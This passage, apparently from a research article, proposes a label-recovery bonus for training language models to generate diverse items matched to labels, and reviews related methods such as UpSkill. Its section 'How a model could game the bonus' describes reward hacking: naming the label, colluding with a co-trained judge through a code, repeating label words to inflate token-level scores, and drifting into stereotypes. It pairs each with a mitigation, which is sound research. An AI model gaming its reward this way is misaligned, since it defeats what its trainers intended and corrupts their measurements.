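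The careful grader solves the problem in this example, so DARLING's effect on a list of labels would depend heavily on whether the quality score reflects how well each item fits its label. The paper didn't test this, because its experiments varied the prompts but measured difference only among answers to the same prompt.

### A reward for recovering the label

A more direct remedy is to add a bonus when a judge can recover the label from the item:

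reward = quality × difference + λ log₂[K × q(label | item)]

K is the number of labels, q is the probability that the judge gives to the correct one, and λ sets the size of the bonus. With four labels, the logarithm is 0 when q is 0.25 (chance), 2 when q is 1, and −2.3 when q is 0.05. If the labels are equally common, the logarithm's average can't exceed the mutual information between label and item.

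A judge who goes by topic would give the full bonus to both sets in the table with 2 bits of mutual information, whether they have one suitable topic per label or four. Similarly, the reward for difference would be the same for four suitable topics per label as for four shared topics. Only the set with four suitable topics per label earns both the full bonus and the maximum reward for difference.

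Zhang, Galley and colleagues used a similar reward for chatbots in 2018. No published experiment seems to use such a reward to train a model on a list of meaningful labels, though one could easily have gone unnoticed.

*UpSkill* (Shah, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is the closest recent method. It puts an arbitrary number in the prompt, such as "Strategy 3", and rewards a maths solution for being more likely with that number than it is on average across the numbers. Correct answers get a separate reward. Over training, each number should come to represent a different approach.

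After training on 2,000 school maths problems, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model was more likely to solve a problem at least once in several attempts, with an average gain of 3.4%, and its accuracy on a single attempt did not fall. A Llama model also improved, but a smaller model got worse. These results are encouraging evidence that training can strengthen a label's effect. However, following a label like "Strategy 3" is easier than following a list of traits, because the label can mean anything as long as the model uses it consistently, while an item for "patience" has to be about patience.

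Other methods use parts of the idea:

- *PrLM* (2025) trains a scorer to prefer answers written with a user's profile over answers written without one. The scorer's input is the request and the answer but not the profile, so it can learn what personalised answers generally look like but can't check whether one suits this user.
- *PerMix-RLVR* (2026) includes persona prompts in reinforcement learning, so the label does vary during training. However, the check in its mathematical model covers only whether the answer is correct, not whether it suits the persona.
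- *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization* (2026) uses the mutual information between prompts and responses to adjust the settings of preference training, not as a reward.

### How a model could game the bonus

The model can earn the bonus most easily by naming the label in the item, so the judge should see only a one-sentence summary of the item's central problem, as in a careful recovery test.

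If the judge learns alongside the model, the two could also develop a code, such as one kind of problem for each label, whether or not it fits the label's meaning. A judge that stays fixed during training can't learn a new code, but the model may still exploit its weaknesses, as in Lee and colleagues' experiment. The final check therefore needs a different judge.

Calculating the bonus token by token can create another loophole. *UpSkill* does this, and at each token it gives every label equal weight, even if earlier tokens have already made the label obvious. Suppose an item for one of four labels contains ten words that each have a probability of 0.9 under that label and 0.1 under each of the others. The reward for each word is log₂(0.9/0.3), or about 1.6 bits, so the total is 15.8 bits, although identifying one of four labels provides only 2 bits of information. The model could therefore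 increase its reward by repeating words associated with the label. If a judge scores the item after reading all of it, the reward is at most 2 bits.

Stereotypes are harder to prevent because they make the label easier to guess. Suppose there are 193 nationalities, and the judge gives Norway a probability of 0.30 for a story about neighbours in an Oslo flat and 0.98 for one about a forest spirit beside a fjord. The bonuses are 5.9 and 7.6 bits, so training would favour the second story. With personality traits, the same pressure could produce caricatures like the simulated extraverts whose scores were much too extreme. One solution is to stop increasing the bonus once the judge's probability reaches a modest level. With a limit of 0.30, both Norwegian stories would get the same bonus.

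The bonus can also penalise good items when labels overlap. In the earlier example of owning up to an expensive mistake, a sensible judge might give honesty and courage a probability of 0.5 each. With four labels, the item would earn 1 bit instead of 2, and the model would learn to avoid the topic. To prevent this, the researcher could list the pairs of labels that may share a topic and add each pair's probabilities before calculating the bonus.
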